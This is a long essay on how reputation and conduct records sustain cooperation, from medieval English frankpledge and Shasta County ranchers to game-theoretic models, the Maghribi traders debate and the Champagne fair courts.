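# From village memory to formal records of conduct, and what could carry over to AI systems

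## How small communities keep track of conduct, and why this fails as they grow

Reputation is what others believe about a party's likely conduct, based on reports of its past conduct. It gives people a reason to deal honestly even with someone they will never meet again, because a third person may hear what happened and act on it. For most of history, people remembered these reports and passed them on by talking, and rarely wrote them down. Communities relied on this shared memory for much of what courts, banks and police forces do now. A formal record is a written or digital entry about conduct, tied to a name, number or other identifier, that strangers can consult.

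In the long transition from the village to the modern file, merchant coalitions, courts at trade fairs, credit bureaus, criminal registers and professional licences each took over some job that neighbours had once done for one another. This usually happened after trade or migration had brought together people who knew nothing about each other.

### Common fame and the tithing in medieval England

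English kings of the twelfth century had no police force and kept almost no written information on ordinary people, so they relied on what the neighbours knew. "Common fame" meant what local people generally said and believed about someone, and it carried legal weight. Under the Assize of Clarendon, a set of instructions that Henry II issued in 1166, twelve men from each hundred (a district of many villages) and four from each village had to say under oath whether anyone among them was a robber, murderer or thief, or was reputed to be one. The people they accused went to the ordeal of water, which a suspect passed by sinking. Even a suspect who passed had to leave the kingdom within eight days if many lawful men spoke very badly of him.

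The tithing, a group of about ten men who stood surety for each other, added a financial motive for keeping track of neighbours' whereabouts and conduct. When a member committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. Across most of England, boys joined a tithing at the age of twelve, under a system known as frankpledge. The sheriff inspected the groups twice a year. According to the history blog Daily Medieval, he collected a token penny and fined offences, and the practice was open to enough corruption that Magna Carta limited it. On many manors the lord held the inspection himself, and the villagers had to appear and inform on each other.

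Some of this was written down. *Trials in manorial courts in late medieval England* (Mulholland, 2022) describes manor courts as quick, informal and easy to reach, and many of their rolls survive. But the courts' income went to the lord, so the rolls were mainly financial records, not a way for strangers to look up someone's character. The steward who compiled them did not much care how the court worked.

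The Black Death of 1348–50 disrupted frankpledge by killing members of the groups and sending survivors elsewhere to look for work. Constables and justices of the peace gradually took over. Daily Medieval is a thin source and offers no figures, but the explanation makes sense, because a group can hardly vouch for someone who has just arrived.

### Ranchers in Shasta County

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) gives a much fuller account of a modern community, describing how landowners in rural Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. Ellickson, a law professor, did most of his interviews in 1982. He picked the county because its elected supervisors could change the liability rule area by area. A cattle owner is liable for damage by his strays in "closed range" but mostly not in "open range". The economist Ronald Coase had used this kind of dispute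 to argue that, if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours would agree on the same use of the land under either rule. Ellickson also found that the rule made little difference, but the reason was that residents ignored it.

They followed a norm that an owner answers for his animals, regardless of the law of the area. Someone who found a stray telephoned the owner, who fetched it promptly, apologised and thanked the caller. Owners were not expected to pay for small losses. Neighbours also dealt with each other over water, fences, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and they kept a rough mental account across all of these, so a debt over cattle could be offset by a favour over water. One landowner lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to a neighbour's herd. He turned down the offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have that neighbour in his debt.

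When someone lets the account run too far out of balance, the responses escalate, starting with gossip. One resident spread word that a rancher had been rude when collecting some strays, and got an apology. Tougher measures include driving the animals somewhere inconvenient or threatening to shoot them. Six landowners readily told Ellickson that they had made such threats, although killing trespassing livestock is a crime in California. Complaints to county officials rank above these forms of self-help, followed by claims for money and then lawsuits. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock.

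Gossip worked on people who cared what their neighbours said about them. Families who had ranched there for generations, and meant to stay, feared a lasting stain on their name. Gossip had no effect on the man Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, a large rancher whose herds roamed over other people's property. The owners of small "ranchettes" nearby could see that he did not care what they thought. They reported him to the directors of the county Cattlemen's Association, guessing that he would care what other big ranchers thought, but he did not. The Association's president explained that Ellis, after ten years in the county, was still a relative newcomer. One neighbour finally took him to small-claims court and received $400, which Ellis's insurer paid. According to one resident, others stole his cattle.

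These findings come from one researcher in one district, and people tend to overstate their own neighbourliness. Still, Ellickson checked the court files and asked insurance adjusters, and both supported what the ranchers told him. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, Karsten draws on the history of British settler societies from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century and objects that Coase and Ellickson both explain behaviour with a flawed model of rational economic man. That objection concerns why neighbours cooperate and does not change the lack of lawsuits in the court files.

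The county was also growing fast, from 13,927 people in 1930 to about 116,000 in 1980. The census division that includes the area Ellickson studied grew from 3,049 to 6,784 in the 1970s alone. The newcomers admired the ranchers' ways, but they were the ones who called the county when a cow appeared in the garden, sometimes because they could not tell from its brand who owned it. Ranchers who still let their cattle loose in the mountains each summer had shorter and weaker relationships with the people who came across those cattle, and they followed the norms less carefully than other ranchers.

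### Six questions to ask of any record of conduct

The same six questions can be put to a village and to a credit bureau, and the answers differ more than one might expect.

1. Whom is the record about? In Shasta County talk attached to a person and often to the whole family, while a stray cow led back to its owner through the brand on its hide. In England the tithing made ten men answer for one.
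2. Who observes and reports? Neighbours did, and mostly they saw things in passing, at no extra cost. They also had a motive: a rancher wanted his grass back, and a tithing wanted to avoid a fine.
3. Who keeps the record, and who may consult it? Everybody held a piece and nobody held the whole. Access came with acquaintance, so a newcomer could not look anything up, and the subject of the gossip could not inspect it or correct it.
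4. Who judges? In Shasta County the injured party usually judged his own case, and the neighbours decided whether he had gone too far. The sworn men of medieval England both supplied the facts and settled a suspect's fate, and historians still argue over whether to call them witnesses or judges.
5. What consequence follows? It might be a cold shoulder, a dead steer, a fine or exile. The distinctive one is collective punishment, in which people whom the cheat never harmed refuse to deal with him.
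6. How hard is re-entry, meaning a return under a new identity to escape a bad record? Inside a village it was close to impossible. Moving away was the obvious route, and Henry II tried to block it: outside the boroughs nobody could lodge an unknown wanderer, and even in a borough he could normally stay only one night.

### When helping pays

Biologists and economists have worked out the conditions under which such a system holds together. If the same two people keep meeting, each can repay the other directly. Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation between people who do not meet repeatedly, because a third person who learns that someone helped a neighbour may help that person later. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes direct reciprocity as relying on an individual's own memories and indirect reciprocity as relying on a group's collective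 memory. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave indirect reciprocity its standard mathematical form in 1998, and Nowak reduced it to a single inequality in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006).

Suppose people meet in random pairs and each has a chance to help the other. When one helps, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains a larger amount *b*. Some people are cheats, who never help. The rest are discriminators, who help anyone they don't know to be a cheat. A discriminator knows a given person's reputation with probability *q*.

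Two discriminators who meet each earn *b* − *c*. A cheat who meets a discriminator gives no help and receives it only when the discriminator has not heard about him, so he earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average. In a community of discriminators, cheating therefore earns less than discriminating when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. The chance of knowing someone's reputation must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) notes the parallel with Hamilton's rule, the biologists' condition for helping relatives, which has genetic relatedness in place of *q*.

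With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 0.25. Exceeding it protects cooperation that already exists but is not enough to start it. Among many cheats, a discriminator keeps helping those he has not yet heard about, and he comes out ahead only if discriminators make up more than *c*(1 − *q*) / *q*(*b* − *c*) of the population. The table shows the calculation for the same cost and benefit.

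| Chance of knowing a reputation (*q*) | Discriminator earns from a discriminator | Cheat earns from a discriminator | Share of discriminators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 3.6 | no share is enough |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.0 | no share is enough |
| 0.30 | 3 | 2.8 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.4 | 4% |

A community just above the threshold can fall back below it if a modest number of cheats arrive, but one where nearly everybody knows nearly everybody can start from a handful of decent people. Shasta County in the 1920s was probably near the bottom of the table.

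The inequality does not specify what "knowing a reputation" involves, and theorists have argued about this for a quarter of a century. The simplest scheme, image scoring, counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. A person who refuses to help a known cheat therefore loses reputation, even though the system needs people to do this. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) observes that image scoring does not distinguish punishment from exploitation, because it considers only the act. Under the economist Robert Sugden's "standing" rule, refusing to help a cheat does not harm the refuser's reputation. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) cites work by Panchanathan and Boyd in which, once people make mistakes, a standing strategy can be stable against invaders but image scoring is not.

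People may not follow the better rule. *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012) reports that laboratory experiments suggest people do use image scoring, and finds that image scoring can sustain cooperation after all if reputations have three grades instead of two. Research on which norms survive errors continues in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, which focuses mostly on a family of eight norms called the "leading eight". For anyone designing a record, it is already fairly clear that an entry like "shot a neighbour's steer" means little without the story behind it. People in Oak Run, the hamlet near Ellis's ranch, knew that story.

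### What strangers can sustain

Nowak's condition takes *q* as given. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori studied how far people could cooperate if they knew nothing about each other's past. Two of his results bear on later institutions.

In his model, people meet at random and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma: both do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Nobody recognises anyone else, but cooperation can still survive through contagion. Everyone starts out cooperating, and anyone who is cheated cheats in every later meeting. One act of cheating therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the person who began it. If people care enough about the future, this prospect deters them from cheating.

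Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each person carries a visible label, "such as reputation, membership, or licence", that is updated systematically after each act. A partner does not need to know the person's history, because the label summarizes it.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of this literature, argues that the contagion result is too optimistic because some people cheat no matter what. If one person in a hundred is like that, a village of 150 has one or two of them and a town of 10,000 has about a hundred. Others can hardly tell whether the town has 100 permanent cheats or 101, so an ordinary person who joins them doesn't change how others will treat him. He has no reason to hold back, and neither has anyone else. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that with any fixed share of such people, however small, average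 payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall close to what they would be if everybody cheated. The speed of contagion has little to do with the problem. The number of people who have turned cheat can at most double in each round, so covering the village takes at least eight rounds and covering the town at least fourteen, which is a small difference.

### The arithmetic of growth

In a village, people can keep track of one another's conduct by recognising faces, but this fails as the population grows. A village of 150 people has 11,175 possible pairs, while a town of 10,000 has 49,995,000, so a population about 67 times larger has nearly 4,500 times as many pairs. If each person has one dealing a day with someone picked at random, a villager meets any given neighbour about every five months. In the town, the interval is 27 years, which is too long for the prospect of a grudge to deter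 anyone.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a version of this as well. When each pair meets too rarely, recognizing one another is not enough to sustain cooperation if some people always cheat. Learning what a few other people did is not enough either, if that number stays fixed as the town grows. Wolitzky explains that cooperation becomes possible again, under fairly mild conditions, when people who meet tell each other what they think of everybody else, because the information shared in each meeting then grows with the population. Each person would have to share 148 opinions per conversation in the village and 9,998 in the town, which is impractical.

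The same limit affects *q*, the chance that a person knows the reputation of whoever he is dealing with. Someone who can keep track of 149 others knows everyone in a village of 150. In a town of 10,000 where people deal with each other at random, he knows the other person's reputation about 1.5% of the time, far below the 25% threshold in the earlier example. To reach that threshold, he would need to keep track of about 2,500 people. If he can track only 149, the community can have at most about 600 members. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) add in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that observers may know as little as the people dealing with each other, and may then assign someone a reputation without knowing whom that person was dealing with.

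This problem is less severe in real towns, because people don't deal with one another at random. They buy from the same baker and live on the same street, and a trade or parish can stay as small as a village however large the city. Late medieval townspeople watched and reported one another as keenly as villagers did. Reputation tends to fail between these groups, for example when the baker's cousin from another town asks for credit.

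### What the theory takes for granted

All these models, except the one in which nobody recognises anybody, assume that each person keeps a single identity. Others can recognise a past cheat by his face or label, and he cannot discard his bad reputation, lend it out or divide it among several identities. A village naturally meets this condition because everyone has one body and most people stay put. Once someone can leave and return under a new identity, no punishment can make him worse off than a newcomer, so the community's treatment of newcomers limits how much it can deter cheating by remembering it.

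The models' assumptions about memory are just as generous. In the simplest models, everyone has the same opinion of any given person, and no record is ever lost. In a real community, what is known about someone is held by particular people. It is lost when they die, as in the plague of 1348, and it stays behind when the person it concerns moves away.

States eventually addressed part of the problem, identifying people, through fixed surnames and civil registers. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect legal identity with the growth of trade and cities, once people no longer dealt only with locals they knew well. Merchants who sent goods overseas needed a solution sooner. Some, including the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, used letters to share the kind of news about people's conduct that villagers spread through gossip.

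## Merchant coalitions: the Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could sell pepper in Palermo without leaving home if he had an agent there. The agent unloaded the ship, paid the customs and bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell, to whom and at what price. The merchant saw none of this. The voyage from Egypt to Sicily took 13 to 50 days, the sea damaged cargo, and captains stole from it, so a poor return might mean bad luck or a dishonest agent. An agent could sell the pepper at a good price, report a low one and keep the difference.

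A merchant who expects to be cheated will not send his goods, so honest agents lose work along with dishonest ones. Before the goods leave, the agent needs some way to convince the merchant that the agent will still have a reason to be honest after they arrive.

The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim west, which comprised Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt. Historians know them almost entirely through the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. Unusually, they also left accounts, contracts, court papers and private letters there, mostly in Arabic written in Hebrew characters. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, cite an estimate by the Geniza scholar S. D. Goitein of about 1,200 fairly complete business letters from the eleventh to the thirteenth century.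 Moshe Gil, another Geniza scholar, published 818 letters and other documents, nearly all from the eleventh century. Maghribis wrote about nine in ten of the business letters from that century. People deposited their papers unsystematically, so no trader's correspondence survives complete.

Such a letter fell somewhere between village gossip and a formal record. It put one trader's opinion of another in writing, but a stranger could not consult it.

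The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that this correspondence sustained the trade. Members of what he called a coalition hired one another as agents and would never again hire an agent who had cheated any member. If a known cheat later sent out goods of his own, other members could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

### The wage that keeps an agent honest

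Collective punishment of this sort requires merchants to act on thefts that did not hurt them. A merchant in Tunis loses nothing when an agent robs a merchant in Fustat, so he seems to have no reason to turn down a capable agent over it. Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why he would. Harbord's *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (2006) restates the model in a slightly simpler form.

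There are more agents than merchants, and in each period a merchant can hire one agent at a wage *W*. An honest agent earns the wage, while one who cheats takes a larger sum *α* and leaves the merchant with nothing. An agent without a merchant earns a small income *u* elsewhere. At the end of the period the merchant keeps or replaces his agent, but with probability *τ* they have to part for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade routes. An unemployed agent who isn't known to have cheated finds a new merchant with probability *h*. Everyone values a coin next period at *δ* of a coin today.

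In this invented example, *α* = 10, *u* = 1, *τ* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9. A merchant makes 15 per period by trading through an honest agent, before paying the agent's wage, and 10 without an agent, so he will pay a wage of at most 5.

If nobody ever hires a known cheat, an agent who cheats takes 10 now and earns 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that later income is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 today, so cheating is worth 19 in total. The agent stays honest only if keeping his job is worth at least 19.

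The value of an honest agent's place consists of this period's wage, the prospect of still holding the place next period, and the prospect of having to look for another with a clean name. Call the value of looking *U*. Half the time he finds a place worth 19 at once, and otherwise he earns 1 and tries again, so *U* = 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9*U*), which gives 18.18. The lowest honest wage is what remains:

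*W* = 19 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 19) − (0.9 × 0.1 × 18.18) = 1.97

The merchant can easily afford this. Harbord's version ends here because it assumes that nobody hires a known cheat. Suppose instead that a cheat finds work in any period with probability *k*. At the going wage he would cheat every time he was hired, because he has less to lose than an honest agent. He therefore collects 10 in the periods when he is hired and 1 in the rest. Cheating is now worth 19 + 81*k*, and the wage has to rise until honest work is worth as much.

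| Chance that a known cheat finds work (*k*) | Value of cheating | Lowest wage that keeps an agent honest | Can the merchant afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 1.97 | yes |
| 0.10 | 27.1 | 2.85 | yes |
| 0.25 | 39.25 | 4.16 | yes |
| 0.50 | 59.5 | 6.36 | no |

In the last row, a cheat finds work as easily as anyone else, and no trade takes place. Trade stops once *k* passes about 0.35. The wage is the same whether merchants rehire cheats because they don't care or because the warning letter hasn't arrived yet.

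The same arithmetic explains why the merchant in Tunis turns the cheat away. Suppose he considers hiring a man whom no other member will employ. That man also needs a job worth 19 to stay honest. But if he and the merchant have to part, he faces a lifetime of earning 1 per period, which is worth 10, while an honest agent's prospects are worth 18.18. The job is therefore worth less to him at the same wage, so the merchant must pay him 2.71 to keep him honest, compared with 1.97 for an agent with a clean record. The merchant only has to believe that other merchants will also refuse the cheat, even if he feels no anger, has no loyalty to the victim, and does not think the cheat has a worse character than other men.

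The argument depends on *τ*, the chance that an agent loses his job through no fault of his own. If *τ* is zero, both men cost 1.90, so the merchant has no reason to prefer either and the punishment depends on an arbitrary choice. The model also needs enough agents with clean names for merchants to hire in place of those with bad ones.

Harbord found a further gap in the model. It explains why merchants avoid hiring a cheat, but less clearly why the victim should dismiss him. If changing agents costs anything, and other merchants did not see the offence, the victim does better to keep the man he has. Agents can foresee this, so they cheat. Harbord's solution draws on Greif's own evidence that the traders shunned an agent until he compensated his victim, and then took him back. The payment had to at least equal his gain from cheating, but be small enough that he preferred paying it to permanent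 exclusion. This also handles mistakes better, because a wrongly blamed agent can pay to return.

But a merchant who expects compensation is tempted to accuse an innocent agent. Harbord suggests that the rule letting members cheat an accused merchant may have limited false accusations.

The wage was not always money. Many Maghribis handled each other's goods without pay, in what historians call formal friendships, and in return had someone to handle their own goods abroad. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, found that 71 per cent of the traders who appear repeatedly in the letters acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader with his own goods abroad had more to lose by cheating, because other traders could keep them.

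### What the letters show

The model proves that such a coalition could have worked, but it takes documents to establish whether the Maghribis had one. Two economic historians at Cambridge, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, argued that they did not, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition in operation.

Greif's best example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Rumor spread that he had kept money belonging to a Maghribi elder. Abūn wrote to Hayyim, a former business associate with connections in Sicily, that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody had been repudiated as much as Abūn had. He asked to be remembered to all the Maghribi travellers by name. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the accusation was made in a court of law, that it concerned robbing the government, and that the news had reached only Alexandria. Greif replied that the word translated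 as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered, and that Abūn feared trouble with the authorities but was not yet in it. Greif's argument about the wording is stronger. It seems hard to dispute that people who had lost nothing by Abūn's conduct avoided him.

A dispute from around 1040 is harder to count as evidence for either side. Ya'qūb, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yaḥyā, his agent in Tunisia, of not sending on the money from a sale. Yaḥyā complained that people became hostile and that those who owed him money conspired to keep it. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the hostility to debts of his father's estate and stress that Ya'qūb had gone to court. Ya'qūb had done so several times without getting paid, and he now threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yaḥyā's conduct. The leader of North Africa's Jews comforted Yaḥyā by telling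 him that people remembered Ya'qūb's earlier accusations, so accusers had reputations too. The court seems to have served partly as a place to publish a complaint, which Greif himself allows for.

Edwards and Ogilvie begin their broader case about courts by pointing out that the Maghribis had plenty of them. Traders could go to a Jewish court and, if that failed, to the Muslim authorities, who according to Gil sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Friends who cooperated informally often also had formal partnerships that fixed each man's investment and share of the profit.

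Greif's first rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), reports that less than one per cent of the documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind. The documents reflect thousands of agency relations, about three quarters of them without a legal contract, but include fewer than six court papers that might concern a dispute between merchant and agent. In 2012 Greif compared agency disputes with estate cases, since the law required a court to settle the affairs of an agent who died abroad. Thirteen such estate cases survive, compared with six agency disputes, although each agent could leave only one estate and might enter many agency relations in his life. Courts were also slow and awarded neither damages nor interest. One trader whose partner had been avoiding him since about 1075 gave a representative power to sue only in 1085, after hearing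 that the partner was in Fustat.

Greif concedes that a low number of lawsuits is ambiguous, since it could mean that courts deterred cheating or that they were too ineffective to be worth using. Ellickson could ask the ranchers of Shasta County why they did not sue each other, but historians cannot ask the Maghribis. Edwards and Ogilvie add that Muslim court records may be missing from the Geniza, because it was meant for papers in Hebrew characters and those courts wrote in Arabic script. Greif replies that many Arabic papers survive there anyway, and that legal records form the largest group of historical documents in the collection. These records include disputes over marriages, houses and inheritances but almost none with agents, so merchants probably did rarely take agents to court. That still does not show how much the possibility of going to court kept agents honest.

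The figures support Greif's view that the Maghribi traders seldom worked with outsiders. About 2 per cent of the agents in his sample were Muslims. In the examples that Edwards and Ogilvie brought against him, he found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. That is a small share in a society where people of different faiths cooperated readily in other matters. His critics have the stronger case on how he defined the coalition. Greif protests that he never described it as exclusive, but that is hard to reconcile with his 1989 definition, under which each member "will employ only member agents".

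The two sides moved closer than their tone suggests. On his web page about the exchange, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes the 2008 paper as calling the legal system the Maghribis' main means of enforcing contracts. When Edwards and Ogilvie published *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* in a journal in 2012, they accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts alongside the law, but denied that this web had a clear membership or differed much from what European merchants had. Greif's summary of his opponents is unfriendly, but the two abstracts show the same change of emphasis.

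Scholars still dispute whether the group had a clear boundary and whether Genoa was different. Greif contrasts the Maghribi letters with a sixteenth-century Genoese archive, in which another historian found thousands of letters, none of which disclosed the details of a deal to anyone outside it. The difference is striking, but the two sets of letters are five hundred years apart.

### Goldberg, and the coalition as a network

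Both sides cite Jessica Goldberg, a historian of the Geniza merchants. Greif quotes her 2005 dissertation for the conclusion that traders relied on the merchant community rather than the legal system for much of their enforcement and redress, especially between merchants and agents. By her count, about 15 per cent of the letters' content discusses how other traders behaved, making it the largest subject after reports of transactions. She wrote that Abūn cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates. His case points to a weakness in the system, because a false report could keep harming a trader after he had disproved it.

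She only partly agrees with Greif. She took the traders' phrase for their own circle, *asḥābunā* or "our associates", to cover Arabic-speaking Jewish traders generally, a wider group than the Maghribis, and she said Muslim authorities played an important part in promoting trade. Greif, who quotes her in his own defence, says his main point holds even if the circle was the wider one. He is right, because the wage argument requires only a group whose members hire from within and hear about each other.

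The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein goes further in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*. She proposes seeing the coalition as a network of tight circles of people who know one another well, linked by individuals who belong to more than one circle. On this view, the facts Greif's critics found do not undermine his central claim, because reputation can govern trade under looser conditions than his model requires. A trader needs someone to ask before he hires, but he need not know every member or hear of every offence. Greif also gave this answer to the charge that news did not travel far enough.

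This interpretation fits the letters more easily than the idea of a closed club does. It is also harder to refute, because almost any group of merchants has clusters and people who link them. It leaves open how many merchants a cheat could escape by moving to a distant part of the network.

### When nobody can tell cheating from bad luck

Greif's model assumes that merchants know who cheated. In practice, a merchant in Fustat knew only that his money was short. In *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2017) tested how this uncertainty affects collective punishment in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants in 24 sessions.

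In each session 12 people played merchants and 12 played agents over 12 rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. A merchant could keep his stake, in which case both players earned 10 francs, the experiment's currency. If he sent it, the agent could split the proceeds, 20 each, or keep all 40. Even when the agent split them, chance destroyed the merchant's share with a probability of 0, 5, 10 or 30 per cent, depending on the session. A merchant who received nothing could not tell whether the agent had kept the money or chance had destroyed his share. He could then give the agent a permanent bad reputation, which every later merchant would see. This was free in half the sessions and cost him 5 francs in the other half.

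The marks had a strong effect, as merchants sent their stake to agents with a clean name 81 per cent of the time and to agents with a bad one 28 per cent of the time. The experimenters stress what happened with a small amount of bad luck. When a report cost 5 francs, average earnings per person were 16.25 with no bad luck and 16.48 when it struck 5 per cent of the time, even though the bad luck destroyed money. Merchants seem to have given agents with bad names the benefit of the doubt more often, so more trades took place. Agents' earnings rose from 18.84 to 20.50, while merchants' earnings fell from 13.65 to 12.45.

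The finding is limited. When reports were free, the same 5 per cent chance of bad luck cut average earnings from 17.82 to 16.30. With a 30 per cent chance of loss, merchants ended up with about 9 francs a round, less than the 10 they would have had by never trading. Each combination of conditions had only three sessions, so failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The experiment also leaves out the most important part of Greif's argument. Its merchants offered no wage and could not choose between agents, so an agent with a bad mark never cost more to hire than one without. The experiment does test how people use a bad mark under uncertainty, and its results support Harbord's view that a permanent mark is a crude tool when some of the people who carry it did nothing wrong.

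### What the coalition needed, and who paid

The arrangement worked only if agents placed enough value on future income. In the example, if an agent values a coin next period at 0.8 of a coin today instead of 0.9, the lowest wage that keeps him honest rises from 1.97 to 2.92. At 0.5 it reaches 5.65, more than the merchant will pay, even though a cheat is never hired again. Two of the rare agency disputes in the Geniza fit this, because each agent had found something better than a good reputation among the Maghribis. One had given up trade to study with an alchemist, and the other had made a large profit trading with Byzantine merchants.

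News also had to reach the next merchant before the cheat did. Letters could do this because they went by ship, and agents could travel no faster. Members also had to recognise one another, which they did by name, birthplace and relatives. This made it hard for a cheat to return as a newcomer, because nobody would hire a newcomer without family or friends in the group. Visible labels of the kind Kandori described were unnecessary while the group was small enough for letters to carry news of members' conduct. The correspondence of the century's two leading traders names more than 550 associates, which is large for a village but small for a trade that covered the Mediterranean.

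The members needed no rule against hiring outsiders, because outsiders required a higher wage to stay honest. In the example, a merchant has to pay 2.71 to an honest outsider who expects no other Maghribi to hire him and has no better prospects elsewhere. A known cheat requires the same wage, because the outsider also has no standing in the group to lose. An outsider would therefore get work only where he brought some extra gain that covered the difference in wages.

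This also had drawbacks for the members. Greif notes that the Maghribis considered trade with the Christian world the most profitable, yet they did not use Italy's Jewish traders as agents, despite their communal ties. In Genoa, by contrast, foreigners and people from nearby towns made up a third of those in long-distance trade by 1190–92. A coalition that relies on its own correspondence also has no recourse against a hostile government. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a later ruler barred non-Muslims from the trade between Egypt and the Far East, and the Maghribis merged into the wider Jewish community.

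Merchants dealing with strangers from other towns needed a safeguard that did not depend on knowing the individual, and it helps if a stranger's own group can discipline him. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, Kimbrough and Rubin (2015) ran an experiment where players could see only which group a partner belonged to, and found that the mere threat of punishment by fellow members was enough to discourage bad behaviour. Medieval towns applied a rougher version of this idea by holding any merchant liable for the unpaid debts of his fellow citizens.

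## Merchant courts and trade fairs

From about 1180 to the 1290s, a large share of Europe's long-distance trade passed through four modest towns in the county of Champagne, east of Paris. Troyes, Provins, Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube shared six fairs a year. Each lasted about six weeks, and the merchants then moved to the next, so trade continued almost all year. Flemish and French traders brought wool and cloth, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) also mentions visitors from Germany, Savoy, Scotland and Sweden. None of the towns had been a great centre of trade before, so nearly all the big dealers came from far away.

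Much of the trade depended on promises. Merchants often brought only samples, and when demand exceeded their stock they agreed to deliver goods of the same quality at a later time and place. Drapers sold cloth on short credit. A Florentine could take a Fleming's cloth in Troyes, promise to pay in a few months, and never come back. Traders came from so many places that a given pair might deal only once. The Florentine and the Fleming had no relatives in common and wrote to different people, so the Fleming could not have learned much about the Florentine from letters like those the Maghribis exchanged.

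### A judge with a list

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how little traders can know about each other and still deal honestly. They started with the worst case, in which traders stand in two endless lines moving past each other. In each round, everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner he will never meet again. Kandori's contagion cannot work here because a trader's conduct never affects the people he will meet later, so everyone cheats every time.

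If each trader knew how his partner had behaved, the fear of a boycott could keep everyone honest, even though no pair ever met twice. The traders lack this information, so Milgrom and colleagues add a judge who sells it.

1. Before trading, either party may pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. Each party learns whether the other has asked.
2. If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, they trade honestly. Otherwise they do not trade.
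3. If one cheats, the victim may complain, at his own expense, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
4. The judge investigates and, if the complaint is true, awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge has no means of forcing him.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment permanently. Anyone who asks about him from then on hears of it and will not trade with him.

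The rule that only traders who asked about a partner's record may complain about him gives them a reason to ask. Checking a partner helps to punish past cheats, which mostly benefits other people, and no future partner will know if a trader skipped it, so without the rule he would save the fee. Under the rule, a trader who skips the check gives up his right to damages, and his partner knows this and will cheat him.

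The judge keeps one yes-or-no fact about each trader, so nobody has to pass on opinions about everyone in town, as Wolitzky's gossips would. A cheat who pays also regains good standing, as cheats who paid compensation did among the Maghribis.

### When the court pays for itself

Suppose an honest trade earns each side 10 coins. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 30, and the partner loses 15. Asking the judge costs 2 coins and complaining costs 5. Property loses a fifth of its value when it changes hands in a hurry, so a cheat has to give up property worth 25 coins to pay an award of 20. A coin next round is worth 0.9 of a coin today.

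Asking is worthwhile because the 2 coins buy access to a trade worth 10. An honest trader keeps 8 coins a round, while one who cheats and then pays the award keeps 30 − 2 − 25 = 3. His victim spends 5 coins on a complaint and receives 20. The cheat pays the award because refusing would save him 25 coins but lose him 8 in every later round, a loss worth 8 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 72 today.

The general condition sets the profit from one honest trade at 1. Write *α* for the gain from cheating, *Q* for the fee, *C* for the cost of a complaint, *δ* for the value today of a coin next round, and *f*(*J*) for what it costs a cheat to pay an award of *J*. The system holds together when

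(1 − *Q*)*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *α* − 1 and *f*(*C*).

The award must take away at least what the cheat gained over an honest trade, and it must at least cover the victim's costs. But if it exceeds what future trade at the fair is worth to the cheat, he will leave without paying, and a victim who expects this won't complain. In the example, the judge can award anything from 16 to 57.6 coins.

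The range narrows when merchants trade less often, because each then has to wait longer for his next profit and so values it less.

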